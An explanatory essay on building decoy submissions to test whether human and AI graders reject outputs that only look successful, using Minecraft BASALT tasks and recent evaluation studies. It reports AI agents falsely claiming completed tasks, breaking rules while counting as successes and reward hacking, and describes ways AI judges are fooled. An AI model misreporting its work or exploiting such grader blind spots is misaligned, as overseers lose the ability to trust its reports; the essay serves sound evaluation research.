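# Decoy submissions: testing whether graders reject outputs that only look successful

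## What a decoy submission is and what it can show

A decoy submission, or decoy, is an output that a tester builds to look successful at a task without achieving the task's goal. The tester gives it to the person or program that will later score real outputs. Because the tester already knows that the decoy fails, a passing grade reveals a fault in the scoring.

Two tasks from the video game Minecraft provide simple examples. In one, the player must build a fenced animal pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it. The decoy is an empty pen in the right spot, with a tidy closed fence and a working gate. In the other, the player must make a waterfall and then take a picture of it. In the decoy, the player makes the waterfall by emptying a bucket of water at the top of a cliff, but then walks off and takes a picture of a bare hillside.

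The empty pen looks finished because the fence is the largest thing on the screen and the most obvious product of the player's work. People seldom build a pen and leave it empty, so a viewer may assume the animals are there. But Minecraft players build pens to breed animals for food, and an empty pen doesn't serve that purpose. The unseen waterfall looks finished because the video does contain a waterfall, so a viewer who asks whether the player made one can truthfully answer yes. The failure is in the picture, which is a single frame of the video.

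The tasks come from a real competition, but both decoys are illustrations. No known published study has shown either one to the people who judged the tasks.

### The BASALT competition

The MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, or BASALT, ran as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Teams entered agents, meaning programs that play the game on their own. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. A reward function is a formula that scores an agent's behaviour automatically, and most game-playing agents of the time learned by maximising one. BASALT's entrants got a short description in English instead, along with recordings of people doing the tasks. The instructions in MineRL's documentation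 come to this:

- **FindCave:** explore a plain, find a cave and end the episode inside it, without digging down from the surface. The limit is 3,600 game steps, or three minutes.
- **MakeWaterfall:** use a bucket of water to make a beautiful waterfall in steep hills, move to a good viewpoint and end the episode with the waterfall in view. Minecraft has no camera, so the player's view at that moment counts as the picture.
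- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen next to a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of one kind, and harm neither the villagers nor their buildings.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without damaging anything, then turn around slowly to show the walls and roof. This task allows twelve minutes.

A human judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that did better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned thousands of these choices into scores. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published 3,049 of these comparisons from the 2022 edition, made by 65 crowdworkers.

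Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that scores of this kind are meaningful only relative to the other agents being compared. An agent could finish first without ever completing the task. On FindCave, which the organisers meant to be the easy task, the best entries of 2021 succeeded far less often than people do.

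Agents have improved unevenly since the competition. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that finds a cave in 82% of attempts and makes and photographs a waterfall in 36%, after learning from video with no record of which keys the players pressed. The paper counts a waterfall only if it appears in the final frame, so the unseen waterfall would fail. Every learning method in the comparison scored zero on the pen and the house, while people scored 95% and 100%. The tasks are still convenient for working through the decoy method, because they are short and anyone can picture the ways to fail them.

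### Goals, cues and graders

A *grader* is the person, model or program that decides whether an output succeeded. Examples include BASALT's paid judges, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images as well as text) asked to grade a video, and a program that counts fence posts.

The *intended goal* is what the person who set the task wanted, including requirements left unstated because they seemed obvious. In the pen task, for example, the public instructions forbid harm to the village but don't elaborate. The organisers gave a longer version to the people they hired to record demonstrations. That version, which Milani and colleagues reprint in *BEDD*, lists taking animals out of an existing pen as an example of harm. Two cows in a new pen therefore miss the intended goal if they came from a villager's pen, but a grader with only the short version might not think to check where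 they came from.

A *surface cue* is a visible feature that usually goes with success but does not guarantee it, such as a closed fence or falling water. Surface cues are useful to graders because they are quick to check and mostly right. Milani and colleagues suggest a few for monitoring agents in training, such as counting right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks an agent has placed. An agent that places none has probably not built a pen. Milani and colleagues also warn against training an agent directly on such measures, because agents can easily exploit them.

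A *proxy success* is an outcome that shows the surface cues of success without meeting the intended goal. The standard example, which the BASALT proposal also uses, is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly to collect bonus items, which raised its score, and never finished the race.

An agent can achieve proxy success without an exploit of that sort, and BASALT's own agents came close to doing so through incompetence. The organisers' 2021 baseline agent was trained to imitate the human recordings. According to Shah and colleagues in the proposal, it learned to go near waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but did not typically make any. This is the reverse of the unseen waterfall, since the agent pictures a waterfall it did not make. The retrospective on the same year describes something closer to the decoy. One of the winning teams gave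 its agent a form of memory, and the agent learned to stay near its new waterfall and end the episode there instead of moving away. Shah and colleagues call this a significant difference between success and failure on the task. Weaker agents therefore plausibly made, on their own, the mistake that a tester copies when building the unseen waterfall.

The same pattern appears in office work. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, asked AI agents to build financial spreadsheets from scratch. In one task, the agent must value a company in several steps, and the researchers note that it can skip a step and still get a reasonable-looking number. If it uses a standard spreadsheet function without adjusting for the date, it values the company as of a date 201 days too early, and nothing on the sheet shows the error.

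*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) measures a related problem it calls corrupt success, in which ordinary scoring counts a run as a success even though the agent broke the rules along the way. On a set of retail tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 79% to 58% when such runs no longer counted, and that of a Mistral model fell from 68% to 16%. A language model checked whether the agents had followed the rules, so its errors affect the exact figures, but people reviewed all 131 cases of corrupt success and confirmed more than nine in ten.

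A decoy is a proxy success that someone makes on purpose. The tester leaves one requirement unmet, called the *target defect*, and does everything else properly. In the empty pen example, the animals are missing, and in the unseen waterfall example, the waterfall is missing from the picture.

BASALT's organisers acknowledged in their proposal that human judges might overlook things that matter or give weight to things that do not. They did not consider this a major problem for a competition, where entrants should aim at whatever the judges reward. But they added that in real applications someone would have to make sure the judges' verdicts reflect real value. Decoys are one way to check this.

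### Negative and positive controls

Laboratories have long run checks of this kind. A biologist who tests patients' samples for a virus will also put a tube of pure water through the same steps. If the water comes up positive, something in the procedure, perhaps contamination, is producing false signals, and the patients' positive results are suspect too. The water is a *negative control*, a case in which a sound test must come up negative. The biologist also runs a *positive control*, a tube that certainly contains the virus. If the procedure misses it, a negative result from a patient means little.

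Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, argued that epidemiologists should borrow the habit for observational studies, in which researchers compare groups of people without having assigned anyone to a treatment. Such studies can find associations that are not causal. Researchers can check for these by running the same analysis on two things with no causal link. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook on research with health records, gives the example of a study on childhood illness and later multiple sclerosis. The researchers also tested a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal, which no one believes cause the disease. Two of the three were still significantly associated with it, which suggests that the analysis was picking up something other than cause.

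A decoy is a negative control for a grader. The positive control is an output that the tester knows meets the intended goal, such as the same pen with two cows in it.

Some of the epidemiologists' rules for negative controls apply to decoys almost unchanged. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, tells researchers to define the source of the suspected bias and its expected direction before they run the control. For decoys, this means writing down the target defect before any grader sees the output. The paper also requires that any hidden factor that might distort the main result affect the negative control too. A tube of pure water that skipped half the procedure couldn't reveal contamination from that half. Likewise, a decoy must show the grader the same cues as real outputs, through the same kind of video or file.

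Researchers have already tested AI graders this way. Poeltl and colleagues use an AI judge to mark most of their 129 criteria for a good spreadsheet. They checked the judge on pairs of workbooks, one clean and one with deliberate faults.

### What follows from a verdict

People who rely on a grader usually assume that if it passes an output, the output succeeded. An accepted decoy is a counterexample to that assumption. If a judge passes the empty pen and then passes an agent's pen the next day, the second pass alone doesn't establish that the agent's pen has animals in it, so someone has to look at the pen to find out.

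This result is narrower than a finding that the grader is usually wrong. If no agent in use ever builds an empty pen, every pass the grader gives may still be correct. But that accuracy depends on how the agents behave, which can change. Change is especially likely if developers train agents on the grader's verdicts, because giving an empty pen the same reward does not teach an agent the harder half of the task.

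A rejected decoy supports much less, because a task can go wrong in many ways and each decoy covers one of them. The rejection shows that the grader catches this kind of failure. The judge who spots the missing animals may still pass a pen that holds one cow and one sheep, or one with no gate, and the rejection isn't evidence of how well the judge grades waterfalls.

Even that modest conclusion depends on why the grader said no. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns epidemiologists that a clean result on a negative control can come from two biases that happen to cancel out. The same paper adds that a bad result can have a source other than the one the researcher had in mind. A judge might reject the empty pen because the fence is crooked. A judge might also reject everything, which is the reason for running the positive control alongside. The two verdicts together say more than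 either alone:

| | Grader passes the pen with two cows | Grader fails the pen with two cows |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader rejects the empty pen** | It can tell this proxy success from real success | It may be rejecting everything, so the rejection carries no credit |
| **Grader accepts the empty pen** | It may be going by the fence, and its pass does not establish success | It has probably misread the task or the question |

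Decoy submissions test the grader's *sensitivity to proxy success*, or how well it tells proxy success from real success. One pair of verdicts is only weak evidence of this sensitivity, since any judge can make a careless mistake.

### Why an empty output is a weaker test

A *null submission*, an output that is empty, random or the result of doing nothing, is another negative control worth running, and it is easier to make than a decoy. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, recommends sending empty responses to every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw in the scoring. Milani and colleagues make a similar suggestion for BASALT, where a random agent should do badly on every question put to the judges except which player caused the least harm. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to damage a village, so it meets the prohibitions in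 a task without any skill.

A null submission lacks both success and its surface cues, so it can't show which of the two a judge is looking for. Suppose one judge looks for animals and another looks only for a fence. Both will fail a video of a player standing in a field, but only the first will fail the empty pen, which has a fence and no animals. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the random agent came last on all four tasks in the 2022 competition, but either kind of judge could have produced that result.

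*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a set of difficult tasks for AI agents, uses simple yes-or-no checks to give placeholder files and unrelated screenshots a zero before any judgment of quality. It still avoids AI judges where possible, partly because a general prompt such as "does this look right?" is too soft to separate correct work from nearly correct work, the category decoys belong in.

A team in the 2021 BASALT competition may have run into the same limit while training an agent. The team trained a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour, on pairs of short clips. Human play was always ranked above the agent's play, and the agent's play above random play. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But the agent trained on its scores did not visibly improve, and the team left it out of the final entry. In the retrospective, Shah and colleagues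 tentatively suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart, but that the difference between them held too little information about the task.

A null submission still has the practical advantage that it can be used unchanged on any task. A decoy takes more work because the tester has to identify what a particular task requires and choose which requirement to break.

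## Deriving decoys from the task's requirements

Deriving a decoy from a task takes four steps:

1. List every requirement of the task, including the ones nobody wrote down.
2. Beside each requirement, name the surface cue that a hurried grader would use to check it.
3. Break one requirement and keep every cue.
4. Write down the target defect and the verdict a sound grader should give, before any grader sees the output.

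### Listing the requirements

Start with the public task description, though it is usually incomplete. BASALT's organisers also wrote longer recording instructions and a form for the judges, both of which Milani and colleagues published, and the three documents differ. For the pen, the recording instructions add that only chickens, cows, pigs, sheep and rabbits count, that the pen may hold only one kind, and that the player may kill any others that get in by accident. Neither these instructions nor the public description has a rule against gaps in the fence, presumably because nobody thought it needed one, but the judges' form has a question about whether the animals could escape.

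Comparing versions also reveals requirements that the organisers never fully settled. Under the benchmark's rules, the waterfall picture is whatever the player sees when the episode ends. On the judges' form, the player takes the picture by throwing a snowball while facing the waterfall. A player who does this and then turns away before the episode ends has taken the picture according to the form but not according to the rules. Anyone building the unseen waterfall decoy should therefore leave snowballs out of the video, because a judge following the form could reasonably pass it for the throw.

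Some requirements don't appear in any version. The house instructions, for example, don't mention a door. One way to find these requirements is to ask what the person who set the task would do with the result. They would walk into the house, so it needs a way in. They would breed the animals in the pen, so the animals have to stay there.

Requirements that depend on taste are poor choices for a decoy to violate. The instructions call for a "beautiful" waterfall and a "scenic" picture, and careful judges can disagree about both. If a decoy's only fault is an ugly waterfall, a judge may pass it simply because they like the waterfall.

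### Naming the cues

For each requirement, the tester asks what someone would look at if they had ten seconds to check it. To check for animals in the pen, they would probably look at the fence. To check the site, they would look for a house in the same shot. To check for harm to the village, they would look at whether the buildings were still standing at the end of the video.

The answer depends on the grader. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 study of AI judges that watch agents operate phones, found that judges relied too heavily on the final screenshot and missed evidence from earlier steps, a problem it calls last-frame anchoring. This made the judges in the study overlook real successes, but it could just as easily make them overlook failures. A judge with this problem would catch the unseen waterfall, because the mistake is in the last frame, but would miss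 a cow stolen from a villager in the first minute.

Graders can also treat the amount of activity as a cue. In tests on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges took long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of completion, even when none of the actions had changed anything. So a decoy should contain a normal amount of work. In the recordings that Milani and colleagues published, people took about two minutes on average to make a pen. If a decoy pen goes up in twenty seconds, a grader might become suspicious because of the speed rather than the missing animals.

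### Breaking one requirement

A decoy works best with a single defect, because the tester then knows which fault the judge caught. Breaking several requirements at once makes it more certain that the output really fails, but if a judge rejects a pen with no animals and no gate, the tester can't tell which fault the judge noticed. The same judge may well pass a pen that has a gate but no animals.

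A tester who runs out of ideas can borrow from lists of mistakes that graders are known to make. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* sorts the failures that judges wrongly accepted into three groups. In some, the final screen only resembled the right one. In others, the agent had completed only part of the task. In the rest, the agent had violated a specific condition, such as "nearest" or "cheapest". All three apply to Minecraft. A natural waterfall resembles one that the player made, a pen with a single cow completes only part of the task, and digging down to a cave violates a condition of the cave task.

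### Recording the expected verdict

The record for the empty pen can be short. The target defect is that the pen has no animals in it at the end. The pen meets every other requirement, and the expected verdict is a fail.

That verdict only makes sense for a grader who gives passes and fails, though, and BASALT's judges mostly compared players. On the pen task they also answered six questions about each player: whether the player harmed the village, and whether the pen was closed, held at least two animals of the same type, held only one type, had a gate, and stood next to a house. The empty pen gets the favourable answer on four of the six. The organisers told judges that an empty pen could still count as enclosed, because separate questions covered the animals. An agent that wanders around and builds nothing gets one favourable answer, for not harming the village.

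A judge who prefers the empty pen to the wandering agent has therefore made no mistake, but the empty pen should lose to the same pen with two cows in it. For the unseen waterfall, the form has a separate question for each half of the task. The judge should answer yes to whether the player created a waterfall, and no to whether the video ends with the player looking at a waterfall they made. A tester who records both answers can later see whether a judge missed the failure or noticed it and decided that it didn't matter.

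The form probably makes the judges better at this, because it is hard to answer a question about two animals without looking for animals. The form doesn't specify how much the answer should count towards the overall choice.

### Decoys for the four BASALT tasks

The table applies the procedure to all four tasks. Within each task, the decoys run from crude to near miss. A sound grader asked whether the player completed the task should fail all of them.

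| Task | Decoy | Surface cues it keeps | Target defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | The player stops on the grass outside a cave and ends the episode looking in | A dark cave mouth fills the final frame | The player never enters the cave |
| | The player explores a cave, walks out and ends the episode on the surface | The video shows the inside of a real cave | The player is outside at the end |
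| | The player digs down from the grass into a cave and ends the episode there | The final frame looks like a success | The player dug down from the surface |
| MakeWaterfall | The player never empties the bucket and ends the episode facing a natural waterfall | The picture shows a fine waterfall | The player made no waterfall |
| | The player makes a waterfall, walks off and ends the episode facing a bare hillside | The video shows the player making a waterfall | The picture has no waterfall in it |
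| | The player makes a waterfall and ends the episode facing a natural one nearby | The player makes a waterfall, and the picture shows one | The picture shows the wrong waterfall |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | The player builds a pen and leaves it empty | Closed fence, working gate, house next door | The pen has no animals |
| | The player pens one cow and one sheep | Two animals behind a closed fence | The animals are of different kinds |
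| | The player pens two cows from a villager's pen | The final frame looks like a success | The player harmed the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | The player builds a front wall with a door and windows, and nothing behind it | From the path, it looks like a house | There is no building |
| | The player builds a complete house with no way in | Walls, roof, matching style, slow tour | Nobody can enter the house |
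| | The player builds a complete house with blocks from a neighbour's wall | The new house is right in every detail | The player damaged the village |

Some of these decoys would get past BASALT's form more easily than others. The only direct question for the cave task is whether the player found and entered a cave, and the answer is yes for the player who went in and came out again. The form also has no question about digging, so a judge would have to remember that rule from the task description. The house form has a direct question about harm, but all its other questions are comparisons, such as which house better matches the village or looks nicer, and none is about whether anyone can get in.

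The second cave decoy is the most open to dispute. The recording instructions tell the player to quit once inside a cave, so ending on the surface violates them. Someone who only wanted the cave found might still accept that ending. The tester has to settle such disputes before using a decoy, because a grader that accepts it is wrong only if the output really fails.

### Crude decoys and near misses

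A set of decoys needs both crude and harder ones. If a grader passes the front wall with nothing behind it, there is little point in testing it on stolen blocks. But a grader that rejects the front wall may still do poorly on everything harder, and a test made up of crude decoys won't reveal that.

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) measured how large the difference can be. They used class diagrams, which show the things a piece of software has to represent as boxes and the relationships between them as lines. They copied diagrams that matched a written description, introduced one fault into each copy, and asked AI judges to list the problems. They tested three language models, each with two prompts, on 547 faulty diagrams.

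The judges caught 82.4% of the faults overall. They caught 95.8% of the boxes and 97.8% of the details that came from an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of the cases where a detail was missing from a box. Delcourt and colleagues warn that a test dominated by easy faults makes the judge look better than it is on subtle ones, and they suggest reporting the easy ones separately.

The three lowest detection rates are all for faults where something is missing: a detail, a whole box (72.6%) or a relationship (72.8%). Something that doesn't belong is visible in the output, but a judge can notice an absence, such as the empty pen or the unseen waterfall, only by knowing what should be there.

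These figures probably overstate the judges' performance somewhat. A program counted a fault as caught if any problem on the judge's list closely resembled the fault's description, so a judge that reported problems everywhere would score well. One model caught most of the planted faults but also reported many problems that didn't exist.

### Building decoys by hand

The most direct way to get a decoy is to make one. The tester can choose any defect, including one that no agent has ever produced, and needs neither a grader nor a trained agent to make it. Making decoys is also quick in Minecraft. Milani and colleagues' players averaged about a minute and a half to make a waterfall and six and a half minutes to build a house, so one person could record all twelve decoys in the table in an afternoon.

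This approach is limited to failures the tester can imagine. A decoy made by hand may also look too good. A practised player moves smoothly and places every block with purpose, while an agent tends to stutter and bump into things, so a judge may trust the player more because they seem competent.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran their own copies of seven websites, including a shop and an email service, and altered them to make ordinary tasks harder. In one group of alterations, which they call fabricated success, the site responds to a request as if it had worked but changes nothing. Some pages also show a "Saved" message. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, got the false confirmation and reported the task finished without checking the order's status. Across six agents,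 70% of the 504 runs with fabricated success failed.

Yin and colleagues made these pages to test agents, not graders. They scored each run with a program that compared the site's stored data before and after, so a false message couldn't affect the score. The 70% therefore describes agents that don't check their work and isn't evidence of how often a grader would be fooled.

A tester could still turn such a run into a decoy by giving a grader the screen recording. The "Saved" message would be the surface cue and the unchanged order the target defect. The recording would have to continue long enough to show the order page, or the grader could not tell that the return had failed. Yin and colleagues similarly required every alteration to leave some trace that the agent could observe, because otherwise the test would depend on luck. They also required each alteration to be exactly reproducible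 and to correspond to something that goes wrong on real websites, and both rules are sensible for decoys too.

### Damaging a real success

The tester can make a decoy by adding the target defect to an output that meets the goal, rather than building a failure from scratch. The original then serves as the positive control, and the two differ only in that defect. If a judge passes both, nothing else about the output can explain why the judge missed the failure.

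Video is hard to edit convincingly, but a tester can sometimes make a decoy just by cutting a recording short. A recording of a successful waterfall ends with the player looking at the water. Stopping it a few seconds earlier, while the player is still climbing to the viewpoint, gives a decoy made from real play in which the waterfall is never seen. For the pen, the tester can save the game when the fence is finished and then record two endings, one with cows and one without.

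Text is much easier to damage. In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged good answers to improve rubrics, the lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score an answer. They had a language model compare good and bad answers to 1,000 tasks and work out why the bad ones were worse, then distilled the results into 201 reusable kinds of damage, such as leaving out something required or inventing a fact. For a new task, a model applies one kind of damage at a time to a good answer, and another check confirms that the answer is worse. If the damaged answer scores almost as high as the original, the rubric has a gap.

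One of their examples is a recipe for tahini. The original warns that burnt sesame seeds taste bitter. The damaged copy replaces this warning with the false claim that toasting removes all of the seeds' natural oils. The first rubric had criteria for the ingredients and the order of the steps, and the judge gave both copies 100 out of 100. In another example, the task was to estimate how many words people speak in a day. The damaged copy multiplies 130 by 60 and gets 78,000, ten times the correct product, but still arrives at the original total. Both copies scored 100, although the rubric had a criterion for consistent arithmetic.

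The source of the ideas for damage seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues had a model invent kinds of damage for each task from scratch, the resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 44.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the kinds were drawn from real bad answers. Unrevised rubrics scored 47.9%, so using invented damage was worse than using none. These results come from one fairly weak judge model and concern rubrics rather than decoys themselves, but they are a reason to study real failures before designing artificial ones.

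Making a decoy by damaging an existing output also requires the original to be sound. Delcourt and colleagues point out that deleting a box from a diagram repairs the diagram if the box shouldn't have been there. They inspected 79 difficult cases by hand and found that in 10 of them the change had done little harm.

### Harvesting agents' own failures

Testers can collect proxy successes that agents produce on their own. These are realistic by definition, and they can contain cues that nobody would have thought to fake.

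Agents often report failed attempts as complete, so there are plenty of these to collect as decoys. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two AI coding agents operated simulated robots on 30 tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and folding a T-shirt. Each agent decided when it was finished, and a separate program determined from the logs whether it had succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. On a real robot, one Claude Code program set up three dominoes without checking the distance between them, then wrongly reported that the task was complete.

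A false claim of completion isn't enough to make a convincing decoy. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed the final camera images to an AI judge that had played no part in the episode. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims as failures and 80.9% of Codex's. The episodes with false claims would test a grader that reads the agent's report, but a grader that looks at the images would easily reject most of them. The near misses are more likely to be among the failures the judge didn't recognise. A person would have to sort these, because some of their faults may not be visible in the images.

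Milani and colleagues' collection of human recordings also contains some failures that could serve as decoys. They counted a recording as a success if the player ended the episode deliberately, without dying or running out of time, which amounts to a quick automated grader that relies on a surface cue. By that measure, people succeeded in 93% of the cave recordings. One recording that fits the rule lasts less than two seconds, probably because the player pressed the wrong key. In 67 others, the player finds a cave, doesn't stop, explores it, comes out and goes looking for more, which is close to the second cave decoy in the table. Milani and colleagues found such oddities by sorting the recordings on simple measures and looking at the extremes, and a tester could search agents' recordings the same way.

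Harvested failures are messier than decoys built on purpose. An agent that forgets the animals has often put the fence in a strange place as well, so the tester may have to discard most of these failures or repair the extra faults. Harvesting also depends on agents being good enough that their failures look like successes. An agent that can't close a fence, for example, will never supply a finished pen with no animals in it. GoUp, one of the best entries in the 2022 competition, made waterfalls nearly as often as people did but photographed them poorly, so its videos are a promising source of decoys in which the waterfall is built but not properly photographed.

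### Searching for outputs that a grader passes

The remaining approach starts from the grader. The tester generates many candidate outputs, keeps the ones the grader passes, and then uses a more reliable check to find which of those actually fail.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) applies the idea to computer programs, with automatic tests as the grader. A language model gets a programming problem, a correct solution and the tests, and has one attempt to write a version with a subtle bug. If the buggy version passes, a larger set of tests checks whether it is really wrong. The study also repeats the prompts without the tests, to measure how much seeing them helps the model.

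For the pen, a tester could ask a language model to study a grader's rubric and propose pens that would satisfy it without being useful. The tester would then build the most promising ones, submit them to the grader and inspect any that passed. This can find weaknesses that no one suspected, which none of the other approaches does reliably. An agent being trained against a grader carries out a similar search without being asked to.

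Searching for outputs that fool a grader has two drawbacks. It requires a second check that is better than the grader, which for a Minecraft video usually means a person watching carefully. Also, because the tester keeps only the outputs that fooled one particular grader, their number doesn't show how often that grader is wrong in general, and another grader might reject them all.

For a first set of BASALT decoys, it makes sense to look through agents' failures for ideas, then build or damage outputs so that each has only one fault. Searching is more useful later, once a grader has rejected everything the tester could think of.

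### An office example

The procedure can also be applied to tasks other than games. Suppose a chain of 40 shops has tried longer Sunday hours at 12 of them. A manager gives an analyst the sales data and asks for a two-page report on whether to adopt the longer hours at every shop, with a summary at the top and the workbook attached.

The stated requirements are the length, the summary, the workbook and a recommendation. The manager probably didn't bother to add that the analyst should compare the 12 shops with the other 28 over the same weeks, in case sales went up everywhere. Most managers also wouldn't think to say that the figures in the summary must come from the data, or that any analysis the summary cites must exist.

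A hurried grader would check these last requirements by how the summary reads. A precise figure and a mention of the method suggest that someone did the work, and a workbook with several sheets suggests it more strongly. The decoy has all three. Its summary reports that sales at the trial shops rose 6% more than at the others. The workbook has the raw sales and a neat before-and-after chart for the 12 trial shops, but no comparison with the other 28. The target defect is that the summary cites an analysis that nobody did, and the expected verdict is a fail, even if 6% happens to be right, because the manager would be relying on a guess.

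The easiest way to make this decoy is to alter a successful submission. The tester first writes the honest report, with a sheet that does the comparison, and puts the resulting figure in the summary. That version is the positive control. Deleting the sheet produces the decoy. For a near miss, the tester keeps the sheet, with its title and table, but replaces the formulas with typed numbers. A grader who opens the workbook will find a comparison of the right shops with the right figure at the bottom, and will have to click on a cell to discover that the numbers were not calculated.

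Agents make mistakes much like these. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of computer use, includes a run in which the agent reported on a required command that never appears in the record of its work. In another run, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the spreadsheet, but the result was zero even though the source figures were clearly nonzero. A tester could adapt the spreadsheet error into a third version of the report, which includes the comparison but gets it wrong. The tester would record this version as a separate decoy because the analysis is wrong rather than missing.

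## Checking that each decoy is a fair test

A grader may pass a decoy because the grader made a mistake or because the decoy is faulty. To count a pass as the grader's mistake, the tester has to check the decoy for faults before any grader sees it.

### Confirming that the decoy fails

Suppose a tester builds the empty pen on tall grass and doesn't notice two chickens standing inside. The pen holds two animals of one kind, so a judge who spots them and passes the pen is right, but the tester will record the pass as an error.

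To prevent this, the tester should confirm the failure from a source the grader doesn't use. A tester who only watches the grader's video could overlook the same chickens. Minecraft saves the whole world to disk, so the tester can reopen the saved game and count the animals inside the fence.

The final state of the game doesn't always show whether a decoy failed the task. For the decoy with cows stolen from a villager's pen, the final save shows two cows in a new pen, just as it would for a success. The tester also needs a save from the start of the episode to see where the cows came from. For the unseen waterfall, the final save contains a real waterfall, so the tester has to check where the player stood and which way they faced at the end.

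*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate source of this kind to test AI agents in simulated houses. The agents see only first-person images and must end each task with a report, for example that a lamp is on. A program compares the report with the simulator's record of the house, which the agents never see. Two of the models each left the house in the right state in about 40% of episodes. One of them also reported the result correctly in 37% of episodes, the other in only 17%. Without the simulator's record, it would be hard to tell an agent that failed from one that succeeded but misreported the result.

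Many tasks have no saved state to check, so the tester needs independent experts for those. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, nine graduate students labelled 931 recordings of phone agents as successes or failures. Two to four of them judged each recording separately, using the video, the screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning. Any two students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they discussed their disagreements until they settled on a label. With that much disagreement, a single expert's opinion is not enough to certify a decoy.

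Language models are a cheaper but weaker way to label cases. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had panels of three models score work that agents had done with software tools. They kept the models that had produced the work off the panels and discarded cases that were still ambiguous after a second review. Two people also independently compared 291 pairs of runs. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That suggests most pairs had a fairly clear answer, but it doesn't measure how well the two people agreed with the panel.

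Testers of AI graders have another reason to avoid AI-generated labels, because similar models may have the same blind spots. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) faced this problem in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, where models revised answers on an AI judge's advice. They scored the revisions with a program, because a second judge that made the same errors as the first would have counted revisions based on those errors as improvements.

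### Cases on which informed people disagree

Some decoys are debatable failures, like the one in which the player explores a cave but ends the episode outside it. The obvious way to settle this is to ask several people and take the majority answer.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show how a majority can mislead. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one person may consider more than one rating correct because the instructions lack context or only partly define a concept. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each person is sure of a different answer.

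Suppose ten people watch the cave video, have to answer yes or no, and all answer no. They may all be certain, or they may all think either answer is reasonable but prefer the stricter one. The tester sees the same vote in both cases. But in the second case, an equally competent but more lenient grader will pass the video, and the tester will wrongly record a mistake.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, forced choices can't distinguish these two situations unless the options cover every combination of answers a rater might consider correct. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it when both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can tick every answer they would accept.

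The difference can affect which AI judge looks best. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen with the fuller ratings. But tasks such as rating toxicity are vaguer than checking whether a pen has animals in it. For most decoys, the problem will arise only when the instructions are unclear.

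Before using a decoy, the tester can ask a few people who know the task whether a pass, a fail or either would be reasonable. If several answer "either", the simplest response is to drop the decoy. The tester can instead keep it as an ambiguous case to see which way a grader leans, but exclude it from the *decoy acceptance rate*, the share of decoys that the grader passes.

Another option is to clarify the task, for example by telling graders that the player must be inside the cave at the end. Graders then need the same instructions when they score real agents, or the decoy will have tested them on a different task. Clearer instructions can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item on an underspecified one.

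*OSReward* includes a run in which an agent presents a documentary as recently popular, with no evidence, although the screen shows that it dates from 2017. An old film can become popular again, so the date alone doesn't make the answer wrong. A decoy based on this run would be fairer if the task asked for a film released in the past year.

### Keeping the defect in view

A decoy that certainly fails the task is still a poor test if the grader can't see the failure. Suppose the grader gets only the last frame of the video, and the player ends the episode downhill from the empty pen, where the fence hides the ground inside. Even a careful grader can't tell this pen from one with two chickens in it, so its verdict is a guess and shows nothing about its judgement. Ending the episode with the player looking down into the pen, with the whole floor in view, fixes the decoy.

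Kumar and colleagues measured how much missing evidence matters to AI judges of text by having a judge check the same text with and without the source material it was meant to follow. In one example, an assistant had retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house, then answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. The judge found no error in three attempts without the passages, because the answer reads as careful and honest. When it was given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range per square foot.

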